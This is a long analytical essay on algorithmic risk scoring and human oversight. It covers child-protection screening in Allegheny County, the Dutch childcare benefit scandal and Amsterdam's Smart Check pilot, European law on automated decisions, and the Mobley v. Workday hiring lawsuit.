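In all of these studies, the county learns whether a child needed protection mainly by investigating, and the tool influences whom it investigates. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose the county receives 1,000 reports, and the tool gives half of them a high score. If investigators visited every family, they would remove a child from 100 of the high-scoring families and 40 of the low-scoring ones, so the tool's recall is 100 out of 140, or 71%. The county visits all 500 high-scoring families. The recall it estimates from its records depends on which, if any, of the other 500 it visits. In the table, "scaled up" means assuming that the unvisited low-scoring families are like the visited ones.

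| Low-scoring families investigated | Removals among them | Recall from known removals | Recall scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | Unknown |
| 150, chosen by staff | 24 | 81% | 56% |
| 150, chosen at random | 12 | 89% | 71% |

If nobody visits the low-scoring families, the tool appears to miss no children. If staff choose 150 of these families to visit, they pick the reports that sound worst and find 24 of the 40 children. Applying that rate to all the low-scoring families gives an estimate of 80 children, twice the true number, because the families staff skipped were safer than those they visited. Only choosing the families at random gives the right estimate.

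The problem gets worse if the county trains the next version on these records. Without visits to low-scoring families, the records would show no children removed from them, so the new model would score similar families even lower. Past contact with child protection also affects the score, so an investigation that finds nothing can make another one more likely.

In Allegheny, staff judgement limits how many cases are missed because of a low score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores. Some missed cases also come to light when a teacher or neighbour calls again. But a second call depends on somebody noticing a problem, and few people see a toddler who rarely leaves the house.

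An investigation can also change the outcome it is meant to reveal. Cheng and colleagues assume that a child is less likely to be removed, and more likely to be reported again, if the county does not investigate. When the tool and the staff disagreed, the records show only what happened after the staff's decision. This is one reason to give little weight to the accuracy figures for the tool alone.

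Random checks would solve most of this, but they are much harder to justify here than in document review. An investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, may collect medical records, and has up to 60 days to finish. In the example, 138 of the 150 families chosen at random would be investigated without having a child removed, and most would have had no visit if the county had relied on its staff's judgement. Random selection would also find 12 fewer children in danger than the staff's choices would. A county could limit the checks to families just below the cutoff, where the decision is close, but it would learn nothing about families with the lowest scores.

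An agency can compare screeners to estimate how many children they miss, without investigating families at random. Suppose two screeners each receive 1,000 similar reports. The stricter one sends 500 for investigation, leading to 90 removals, and the more lenient one sends 300, leading to 75. The extra 200 investigations produced 15 more removals, so the lenient screener probably missed about 15 children.

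The comparison only works if reports reach screeners more or less by chance and the screener who investigates more families would investigate nearly everyone the other would. It cannot reveal children whom both would miss. A tool that makes screeners more consistent can also weaken the comparison. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less from screener to screener after the launch, which they take as a sign of more consistent decisions. If screeners also came to agree more about which families to investigate, researchers would have fewer differences from which to estimate the tool's misses.

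Another approach is to randomise whether workers see the score, instead of randomising investigations. In *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), child-protection workers in a different setting saw a similar score for some reports and not for others. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, children went to hospital with injuries less often when workers had access to the score. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, much as cancer registries record tumours that screening missed. The racial gap in investigations also narrowed among low-scoring children, though only 4% of the children in that system were Black. However, this approach means workers decide some cases without information that might have helped, and injuries are a poor measure of neglect. The experiment also tests whether showing the score helps and doesn't measure the score's recall.

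### What the override is worth

The county's main assurance about the tool is that people make the decisions. Staff can override it, and in some respects this is a real check. They have information that the model lacks, above all the call itself, and they form a view before they see the score. They also use the override. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors overrode the default to investigate for 21% of the children it covered. De-Arteaga's figure is higher, at 34%, but it counts the flags that staff actually saw, including the false ones.

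The rules make it easier to err toward investigating. Under the first version's rules, a supervisor who dropped a flagged report had to document the reasons. If the child later came to harm, that document would carry the supervisor's name. If the supervisor let the investigation proceed and it found nothing, the family would suffer for it, but the supervisor would only have followed the default. A cautious supervisor will therefore approve some investigations that she thinks are pointless.

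Asking staff for written reasons is still sensible, because someone can then review the decision. The county could reduce the imbalance by also asking for a reason when staff investigate a family that the tool rated low-risk.

A screener's responsibility for a mistake depends on what she could have known. Suppose a caller says that a two-year-old is alone in a flat, the score is 4, and the screener recommends no visit. She heard the allegation, so it is fair to ask why she discounted it. Now suppose the caller is vague and the score is low because the parents' history is in another state and missing from the county's records. The screener can't see that history either. If the county defends itself by saying that a person made the decision, it is using her as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

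Screeners did not decide that the model should predict removals, that a household should get the highest score of any child in it, or that investigation should become the default at a score of 18. Those decisions affect thousands of families, and a screener can correct their effects only one call at a time, so the county's managers should answer for them.

Staff also need to find out when they were wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that, before the county introduced the tool, screeners did not learn what happened to a family after their recommendation. If that is still the case, a screener who overrides the tool for ten years may never learn whether her overrides were right. The county already records investigations, removals and repeat reports, so it could send her the results. It could also compare the flagged families that different supervisors dropped, to see whether some supervisors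 override the tool more wisely than others.

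## Dutch benefit checks: a hidden risk score and an explainable one

When software selects benefit claims for a check, high scores can do the most damage, whereas in child protection the worst mistakes are low scores that leave a child in danger. An incorrect benefit claim that nobody checks costs the state money, but a check can delay an honest family's payments, and in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal it could leave the family in debt for years.

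The tax authority's model for childcare benefit gave officials a risk score without reasons. Amsterdam later built Smart Check, a model for welfare applications, and people could break down its scores by input. Both models were meant to choose whom an official would investigate.

### The tax authority's score

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks some applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model that selected applications for checking. The model scored each application's risk of being inaccurate, and could change its scoring as it learned from experience. An official then checked the high-scoring applications manually, without any information about why they had scored high.

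DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that the model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as one of its inputs and that, according to Amnesty, this gave people of other nationalities higher risk scores.

For two decades the tax authority also kept a secret blacklist of people linked to "signals" of possible fraud, some of which were unsubstantiated. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, being on the blacklist raised a parent's risk score, and an audit showed that the authority had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". An official's suspicion could therefore raise a parent's score years later, even though the score seemed independent of any official's judgment.

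The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch* (2022) reports that the authority selected parents of foreign descent for supervision up to twice as often as parents of Dutch descent. The citizenship question can't fully explain this, since many parents of foreign descent are Dutch citizens. Some other inputs may have been proxies, meaning apparently neutral facts, such as a postcode, that correlate with nationality or ethnicity.

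### What the model did and what the rules did

A high score led to a check. The outcome then depended on the rules and on the officials who applied them. Until 2019, a parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents each include 100 who have made a small mistake. The authority checks 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, and every check finds any mistake. It catches 20 parents in the first group and 10 in the second. If each has to repay only the €300 they were overpaid, the first group loses €6,000 and the second €3,000. If each has to repay a full year's benefit of €10,000, the losses are €200,000 and €100,000. Under either rule, the first group loses twice as much because it is checked twice as often,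 but the harsher rule makes a small mistake disastrous for the parents caught in both groups.

The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The model selected only some of them, because officials also investigated all the parents who used particular childcare agencies. Amnesty's FAQ about its report, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

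Even so, the lack of reasons made the other failures harder to correct. An official who saw only a high score could not tell that it rested on citizenship or a rumour, and neither could the parents. The press report in the AI Incident Database describes one mother, born in the Netherlands to a family with Surinamese roots, whose selection nobody has explained. Having twins may have contributed, because it meant she needed more support.

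*Fair decision making in justice with AI*, by the Dutch research organisation TNO, blames "blind adherence" to strict rules and says that human intervention in these cases turned out not to be very meaningful. An explanation would have helped an official question a selection, but it wouldn't have given the official the power to reclaim €300 instead of €10,000.

### Who answered for the scandal

A parliamentary report in December 2020 found institutional bias and said that the authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the next month, but a year later he returned as prime minister with a coalition of the same four parties.

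In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for processing data on applicants' dual nationality in a discriminatory way. In April 2022 it fined the administration another €3.7 million over the blacklist. The tax administration paid both fines to the state out of public money.

Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal case against the tax authority. The state has promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. It also has to reassess each parent's file individually to work out what else it owes them, which has taken years.

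The tax authority still uses software to select cases. In August 2025 the data protection authority urgently asked it for a plan to check whether its selection tools comply with the law, including the rules on discrimination (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The plan was due on 1 December 2025, almost five years after the cabinet fell. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

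### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. A caseworker in the city checks each welfare application for irregularities and may send it to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced, and payments may stop while they work. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. The city hoped that Smart Check could take over the caseworker's first selection, sending fewer people to the investigators while catching more real errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

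The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a self-explaining model that adds up contributions to a score, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network does. The contributions came directly from 15 facts about the applicant, including assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. If one address added −0.2 to the score and four added +0.5, anyone could see that the extra addresses had raised an applicant's risk score by 0.7.

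The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its objections led the city to drop age and use fewer inputs, but after six months the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was "disproportionate".

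Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but their fear was reasonable. Officials and consultants are also poor judges of whether recipients trust such a system. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, people who do not receive benefits consistently overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when researchers pay them to guess accurately. A right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly.

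### The bias tests

The city defined fairness as applicants who had done nothing wrong facing investigation at similar rates across groups. In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality, although it did not use nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

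The team then reweighted the model's training data. Suppose past investigations found serious errors in 50 of 100 applicants with a non-Western nationality and 40 of 100 with a Western one. If each of those 50 applicants with errors counts as two-thirds of a case, the first group has about 33 errors among 83 weighted cases, or 40%, the same rate as the second. This makes the model less likely to give high scores to people who resemble the first group. Amsterdam also gave more weight to the errors of applicants with a Western nationality.

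The reweighting worked on past cases, so the city began a pilot in 2023. It ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and a person also reviewed each one.

| What the city tested | Whom it wrongly flagged more often | Success at finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| First model, past cases | Non-Dutch nationals and men | Not reported |
| Reweighted model, past cases | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch nationals | 20% more accurate than caseworkers |
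| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch nationals and women | No better than caseworkers |
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women | Basis for comparison |

In the pilot, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers did, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* who investigated the project also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not tested for. European privacy law stopped the city from sharing data on individual applicants, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, as far as it knows, no one had done this kind of remote audit before.

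Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. De Koning's team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimates it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

The city's caseworkers have gone back to selecting cases without software, and they are biased too, according to the city's own test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds this uncomfortable because stopping the pilot did nothing about that bias. But a city that can't show its model is better than its staff has little reason to use it. It could still use what it learned from the test to correct its caseworkers' bias.

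### What explainability added

The model's design made it easier for outsiders to examine. Once the city disclosed it, the journalists could invent an applicant and see how each fact changed the score. An investigator could also have seen whether a score depended on information he knew was wrong, such as an address the applicant had left years before. Neither the official nor the parent could have checked this in the childcare system.

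But the explanations alone could not have shown the bias, because nationality was not an input. The city found the bias by sorting past applicants by nationality and counting wrongful flags, which it could have done equally well with a model that nobody understood. The Participation Council did not need explanations of the scores either. It objected to scoring people at all, and to particular inputs that it could read from a list.

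The journalists do not explain why the model did so much worse in the pilot. One likely cause is that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, most or all of which concerned people somebody already had reason to investigate. Child-protection records are limited in the same way, because an office learns little about families it never visits.

Suppose a model flags 70% of applications with serious errors and 20% of those without. Of 1,000 past investigations, 400 found errors. The model flags 280 of these and 120 of the other 600, so 70% of its flags are right. The same model then screens 1,000 new applications, of which 50 contain errors. It flags 35 of these and 190 of the other 950, so only 16% of its flags are right. The model and its explanations have not changed, and each of the 190 people wrongly flagged could receive a true account of why the model flagged them.

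The reweighting may have failed for a similar reason. It corrected a link in the old records between nationality and errors, but among new applicants that link may have been weaker or reversed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also warned that equal treatment of migrants as a group would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts says one can "only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". A live test with a person reviewing every application is about the least harmful way to find out. The city checked whether its trust was warranted, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, before it depended on the system.

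De Zwart asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. If such a system flagged someone by mistake, that person would get an unnecessary letter.

### When European law treats selection as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids decisions based "solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects for a person, such as a refusal of benefits, or affect them "similarly significantly". It makes exceptions when a contract requires the decision, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person has given explicit consent.

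An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having software produce the score and a person sign the decision. The leading ruling on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked how SCHUFA calculated her score, and it described its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA said its clients made the actual decisions.

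The Court held that the score was itself a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that treating the score as merely a preparatory act would leave a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score if it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a finding of fact. The German court had reported that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". An organisation that wants to rely on its human decision-makers therefore needs to know how often they depart from the score. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County dropped about a third of the reports their tool flagged, so their use of it would probably fall outside the ruling even if the ruling had force there.

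Benefit checks are harder to classify, because the score determines who is checked but a person decides what the check has found. The Dutch state's lawyers thought that such selection could well fall under Article 22. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, takes a more permissive view in its opinion *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It agrees that selecting someone for a manual check is a decision, and adds that software that marks 1% of applicants as risky has also profiled the other 99%. But it holds that an ordinary, foreseeable check does not normally affect anyone significantly, even if it takes some time or makes a mistake more likely to be found.

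However, the authority says an automatic selection may have a significant effect if it alone prompts an unannounced home visit, or if it leads to repeated investigations, a risk label that other agencies can see, or a greater chance of serious consequences. By this standard, the childcare model's selections should count as significant, because under the rules of the time a check could ruin someone over a small mistake. Smart Check is harder to classify, because asking for a missing document would be an ordinary check, but visiting the applicant's home unannounced might not be.

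The law on this is still unsettled, as the Dutch government said in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament.

### A right to an explanation

Where Article 22 applies, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling on what that means. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision.

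According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the firm has to explain the procedure and principles it applied, but need not disclose the algorithm. If it claims that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or a data protection authority can examine the material in private and decide how much the customer may see. A model like Smart Check makes this duty easy to meet, because the city could tell an applicant which facts raised her score and how much lower it would have been with one address instead of four.

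This right applies only if the automated step counts as a decision with significant effects, so a claimant who faces only an ordinary check may not have it. The Dutch authority partly fills this gap with administrative law, which requires the final decision on a claim to disclose that software helped select the case. Because the disclosure comes after the investigation, it can help the claimant contest the result but not avoid the check.

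### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard their output. Deployers must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

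The Act exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk, including some that only perform a preparatory task for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their reliability or behaviour. Smart Check profiled every applicant, so a city could not claim the exemption for a similar system, even though selecting applications for an investigator to check sounds like a preparatory task. A tool that only sorted applications by date could probably qualify.

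These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, has postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, such as benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. Until December 2027, benefit claimants have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

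### The defence that a human decided

The Dutch authority sets a demanding standard for human involvement. An official must understand how the selection works and how it shapes the final decision, and must be able to prevent or change the consequences. The childcare officials saw a score without reasons, so they could not have had that understanding. An explainable model would have solved this problem, but where the rules required officials to reclaim a whole year's benefit, they still could not have prevented or changed the consequences.

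Many agencies seem to set themselves an easier standard. For *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) sent a questionnaire to 86 Dutch public bodies and held group discussions with 11. Many saw no connection between selecting a case and judging it, because they believed an official handles a selected file like any other. Some were still working out which selection tools they used. Only 36 bodies completed the questionnaire, so the findings are indicative, and the researchers did not observe how officials handled files.

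An official may well be as impartial as these agencies believe, but radiologists have followed wrong suggestions on mammograms, so his impartiality should be tested. An agency could mix some randomly chosen claims into the official's pile without marking them, then compare how often he finds fault with equally sound claims.

Even an impartial official cannot undo the selection. In Amsterdam, investigators cleared more than half of the applicants they investigated, so they were evidently not just confirming suspicions. If they had treated Smart Check's flags the same way, the city could truthfully have said that a person decided each case, unlike in SCHUFA, where a low score led to a loan refusal in "almost all cases". But the people they cleared would still have been investigated, and if the city had let Smart Check replace the caseworker, no person would have chosen them for investigation.

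## Job applications: whether the software vendor answers for rejections

Amsterdam built Smart Check for its own caseworkers, so the city would have had to answer both for the model and for how officials used it. Employers usually rent their screening software from a company that supplies thousands of others. If the software rejects a good applicant, the employer can blame the model, and the vendor can reply that the employer made the hiring decision. The American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of whether a vendor can be liable for such rejections, but no court has yet decided whether Workday is liable.

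### How an application goes unread

Workday runs the web pages where many large employers take job applications. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three Workday features at issue in the lawsuit. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with the job advert and grades the match from "strong" to "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy. Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest for a new opening. Each employer chooses which features to switch on.

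Whether a grade leads to a rejection depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the recruiter has time to read 40 applications. If she starts with the best grades, the software has chosen which 40 she reads, and she never opens the other 160. If she reads applications in order of arrival and glances at each grade, the software only advises her on the ones she reads. An employer can also set a rule that automatically rejects some applicants, such as those who say they have no driving licence.

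A rejected applicant can't tell which of these happened. With one vacancy, 199 of the 200 applicants will be rejected whatever the software does, so a rejection reveals almost nothing about its cause. Someone Fetch passes over may never learn there was a vacancy. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that, according to experts, one possible reason for the small number of lawsuits is that many applicants don't know employers use AI at all.

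The employer sees little more, because it never learns how the people it didn't interview would have performed. The recruiter could read a random sample of the unopened applications, as lawyers do with their discard pile, but that would only compare the software's choices with her judgement, which may be biased too.

### Mobley's complaint

Derek Mobley is a black man over forty who has a finance degree and suffers from anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that every application failed. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that an email at a similar hour made him think, "This is a bot."

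Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. The table combines the docket, as reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, with reports of the 2026 orders.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2023 | Mobley sues |
| 19 January 2024 | Judge Rita Lin dismisses the complaint but lets him amend it |
| 12 July 2024 | Lin lets him argue that Workday is the employers' agent |
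| 16 May 2025 | Lin provisionally allows a group claim for age discrimination |
| 6 March 2026 | Lin confirms that the age law covers job applicants, and dismisses some other claims with permission to amend |
| 29 May 2026 | Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler lets Workday withhold its bias tests |
| 22 June 2026 | Lin allows the amended California claims and one disability claim |
| 10 November 2026 | Workday asks Lin to break up the age group and refuse a wider class action |
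| 9 March 2027 | Date set for the hearing on both requests |

Mobley claims that Workday's tools have a disparate impact, meaning they disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin had to take his factual allegations as true and decide whether they could support a claim. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged nothing to show that Workday meant to discriminate.

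Lin reasoned that employers in many industries had rejected Mobley, and that Workday's platform was the common factor. That is a fair reason to let a lawsuit continue, but it would be poor evidence of bias at a trial. If each application had a 3% chance of leading to an interview, about one applicant in 20 would still get no interviews from 100 applications. If the chance were 1%, more than a third would get none.

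The 1:50 email is better evidence, because it suggests that no person had read the application. But the rejection could have come from a model's grade or from a fixed rule the employer set, and which of these caused it could decide whether Workday is liable.

### What makes a supplier an agent

American laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers and employment agencies, and they count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

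She accepted that Workday could be an agent. On her reading, a third party becomes an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Deciding which applicants to reject or advance is such a function, and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated it to Workday's software.

She contrasted this with an employer who sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the employer chose the criterion and the program only applied it. Under this distinction, Workday would have a good defence if an employer's own rule about driving licences had triggered a rejection, but a weaker one if Workday's model had rated the applicant a poor match.

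Workday argued that it could not be liable as an agent. Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its software to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. The lawyer agreed that an employer who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, which means that nobody would be liable if the vendor weren't.

She also saw no reason to treat software differently from people. A court had earlier held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling employers a program that did the same calculation.

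Lin cited a 1978 Supreme Court case on pensions for the principle that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by handing a discriminatory programme to someone else. An applicant could therefore have a claim against both the employer and the software vendor over the same rejection. Mobley sued only Workday, but the employers may also be liable.

The appeals court for the region has not settled whether a software vendor can be liable as an agent. In 1993 it held that individual supervisors were not, partly because Congress had wanted to spare defendants with limited resources. Lin found that this reasoning did not apply to a large software company, but the appeals court could disagree.

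### The problem of control

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026), an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, makes the fullest case for holding vendors liable, in response to a change in government policy. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination laws, supported Mobley's agent theory in 2024 but withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. Also in 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

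Chang argues that neither change matters, because the agent theory comes from the statute's wording. Congress did not define "agent", and the Supreme Court has held that an undefined legal term normally keeps its meaning in common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. The argument is persuasive because Lin's 2024 order also relied on the statute and earlier cases rather than on the EEOC's guidance.

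But under the common-law definition, an agent must act on behalf of another party, the principal, and subject to its control, and both must agree to this. Workday screens applicants for employers under a contract, so most of this is easy to show. Control is harder to show, because an employer can't see how the model arrives at a grade, let alone direct it.

Chang answers that a principal must have the right to control its agent but need not use it. A client does not tell a lawyer how to argue each point, but the lawyer is still the client's agent. Likewise, an employer can overrule a grade, audit the results, switch off a feature or end the contract.

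This probably satisfies the definition, but it does little to distinguish Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet, which companies can also stop using. The difference is whether the employer has handed over a decision, and showing that requires evidence of what recruiters did with the grades, not just an argument about control.

A Workday spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that the company's tools make no hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". The claim about control is awkward for Workday, because acting under a customer's control is part of what makes someone an agent. Its better argument is that recruiters make their own decisions.

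Chang proposes to settle such disputes by asking how much recruiters rely on the software's output. Under this test, the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never depart from a recommendation, because it then works as a rejection, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. The European court took a similar approach to SCHUFA's credit scores when it asked how strongly the bank relied on them.

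Chang's test makes sense for a single employer but is hard to apply to a vendor with thousands of employers as customers. Workday could be an agent of a company whose recruiters follow every grade but not of one whose recruiters ignore the grades, even though both use the same model. Workday could not know in advance which customers would make it liable. The test also helps Workday argue that applicants should not be able to sue as a group.

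Chang expects vendors to object that liability would cripple their industry, and replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced the same liability for decades without collapsing. The comparison is partly fair, because a staffing agency knows whom it has turned away and why, but a software vendor may not know how its customers used an applicant's grade.

### Whether applicants can sue together

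The age discrimination law lets a judge provisionally approve a group claim, called a collective, so that others can learn about it and choose to join. Judge Lin did this in *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) for people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and, in their words, were denied employment recommendations. More than 15,000 have joined.

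Workday had objected that it recommends nobody and that the collective therefore had no members. Lin pointed to the grades that Candidate Skills Match gives applicants, and to Workday's own website, which advertised "job recommendations". She added that software can take part in a decision even if it cannot reject anyone automatically.

Lin approved the collective because its members share the central question of whether the software puts older applicants at a disadvantage. Suppose it grades 200 of every 1,000 younger applicants as "strong" but only 100 of every 1,000 equally qualified older ones. One employer interviews only people with that grade, so older applicants have half the chance of an interview. Another ignores the grades, so older applicants lose nothing. The answer to Lin's question is the same for both employers, even though only the first has harmed anyone.

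In November 2026 Workday based its argument on those differences. It told the court that two companies had built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday also said that most customers had never used Candidate Skills Match. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case.

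It also compared employers. Bot Mutiny reports that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at the nearly 500 that had not. The figure of 112 is useful because it suggests that fewer than one in five of these employers used the features. The comparison of results is much weaker evidence. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so they would report rejections from both groups even if the software were badly biased.

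A proper comparison would include everyone who applied. If older applicants got interviews less often than equally qualified younger ones, and the gap was wider where employers used the software, that would be evidence against the software. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants obtained did not include it.

Lin applied a lenient standard in 2025 and will now examine the evidence more closely. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few people would pay for a statistical expert over one failed application. The applicants have also asked her to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says would include millions of people. She has not yet certified any class.

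An appeal could undo the age claim whatever the evidence shows, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin disagreed with them again in March 2026, in an order that changed very little, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends.

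### The bias tests that outsiders cannot see

Workday says it tests its products rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups. In May 2026, Beeler refused the applicants' request for the data from those tests. A month later, she refused a similar request for performance figures in the LinkedIn case.

*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a dispute over whether attorney-client privilege covered Workday's bias-testing data. The privilege protects confidential dealings between a client and its lawyers. Workday told the court that its lawyers had curated the data and that the tests were for legal advice, not business. It had not given the data to any regulator. The applicants replied that Workday had lost the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but Judge Beeler held that mentioning the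 tests was not enough to lose it.

A good argument for this rule is that privilege lets a company look for problems without creating evidence against itself. If the company had to hand every test to its opponents, it might choose not to test, and then nobody would find or fix a bias.

But a private test gives outsiders little reason to trust the software, because they learn only that a test took place. Maatman and colleagues, who work at a law firm, advise companies to run their bias tests under a lawyer's direction so that the results stay privileged. If vendors follow that advice, they may never publish their most informative tests.

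Privilege does not stop an outside expert from running a new test, but the expert needs data on applicants. Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. Some customers had already told the applicants to ask Workday for the data. She encouraged the two sides to reach an agreement, and ordered Workday to produce reports it had filed on its own workforce's make-up, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

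Together, these rulings leave the applicants in a difficult position. Workday says there is no evidence that its software scored most of them, but hundreds of employers outside the lawsuit hold most of the records that could show whether it did.

### Asking for the file instead

Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold*, seeks to get applicants this information directly. Job applicants sued the vendor Eightfold AI in a California court in January 2026. One of their lawyers, Jenny Yang, used to chair the EEOC. They sued under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law, which legislators wrote with credit reports and background checks in mind, and did not claim discrimination.

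The federal law requires a firm that compiles reports on people for employers to let those people see what it holds on them and dispute mistakes. An employer must also show an applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. If these rules covered Eightfold's software, applicants would know that it had assessed them, and they could correct errors such as a wrong job title or a missing qualification. They could do this without proving that the software treats any group unfairly.

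Chang suggests that the lawyers avoided the agent theory because Eightfold only makes recommendations for a recruiter to review. That may be right, but avoiding a statistical dispute like the one over Workday would have been a sufficient reason on its own.

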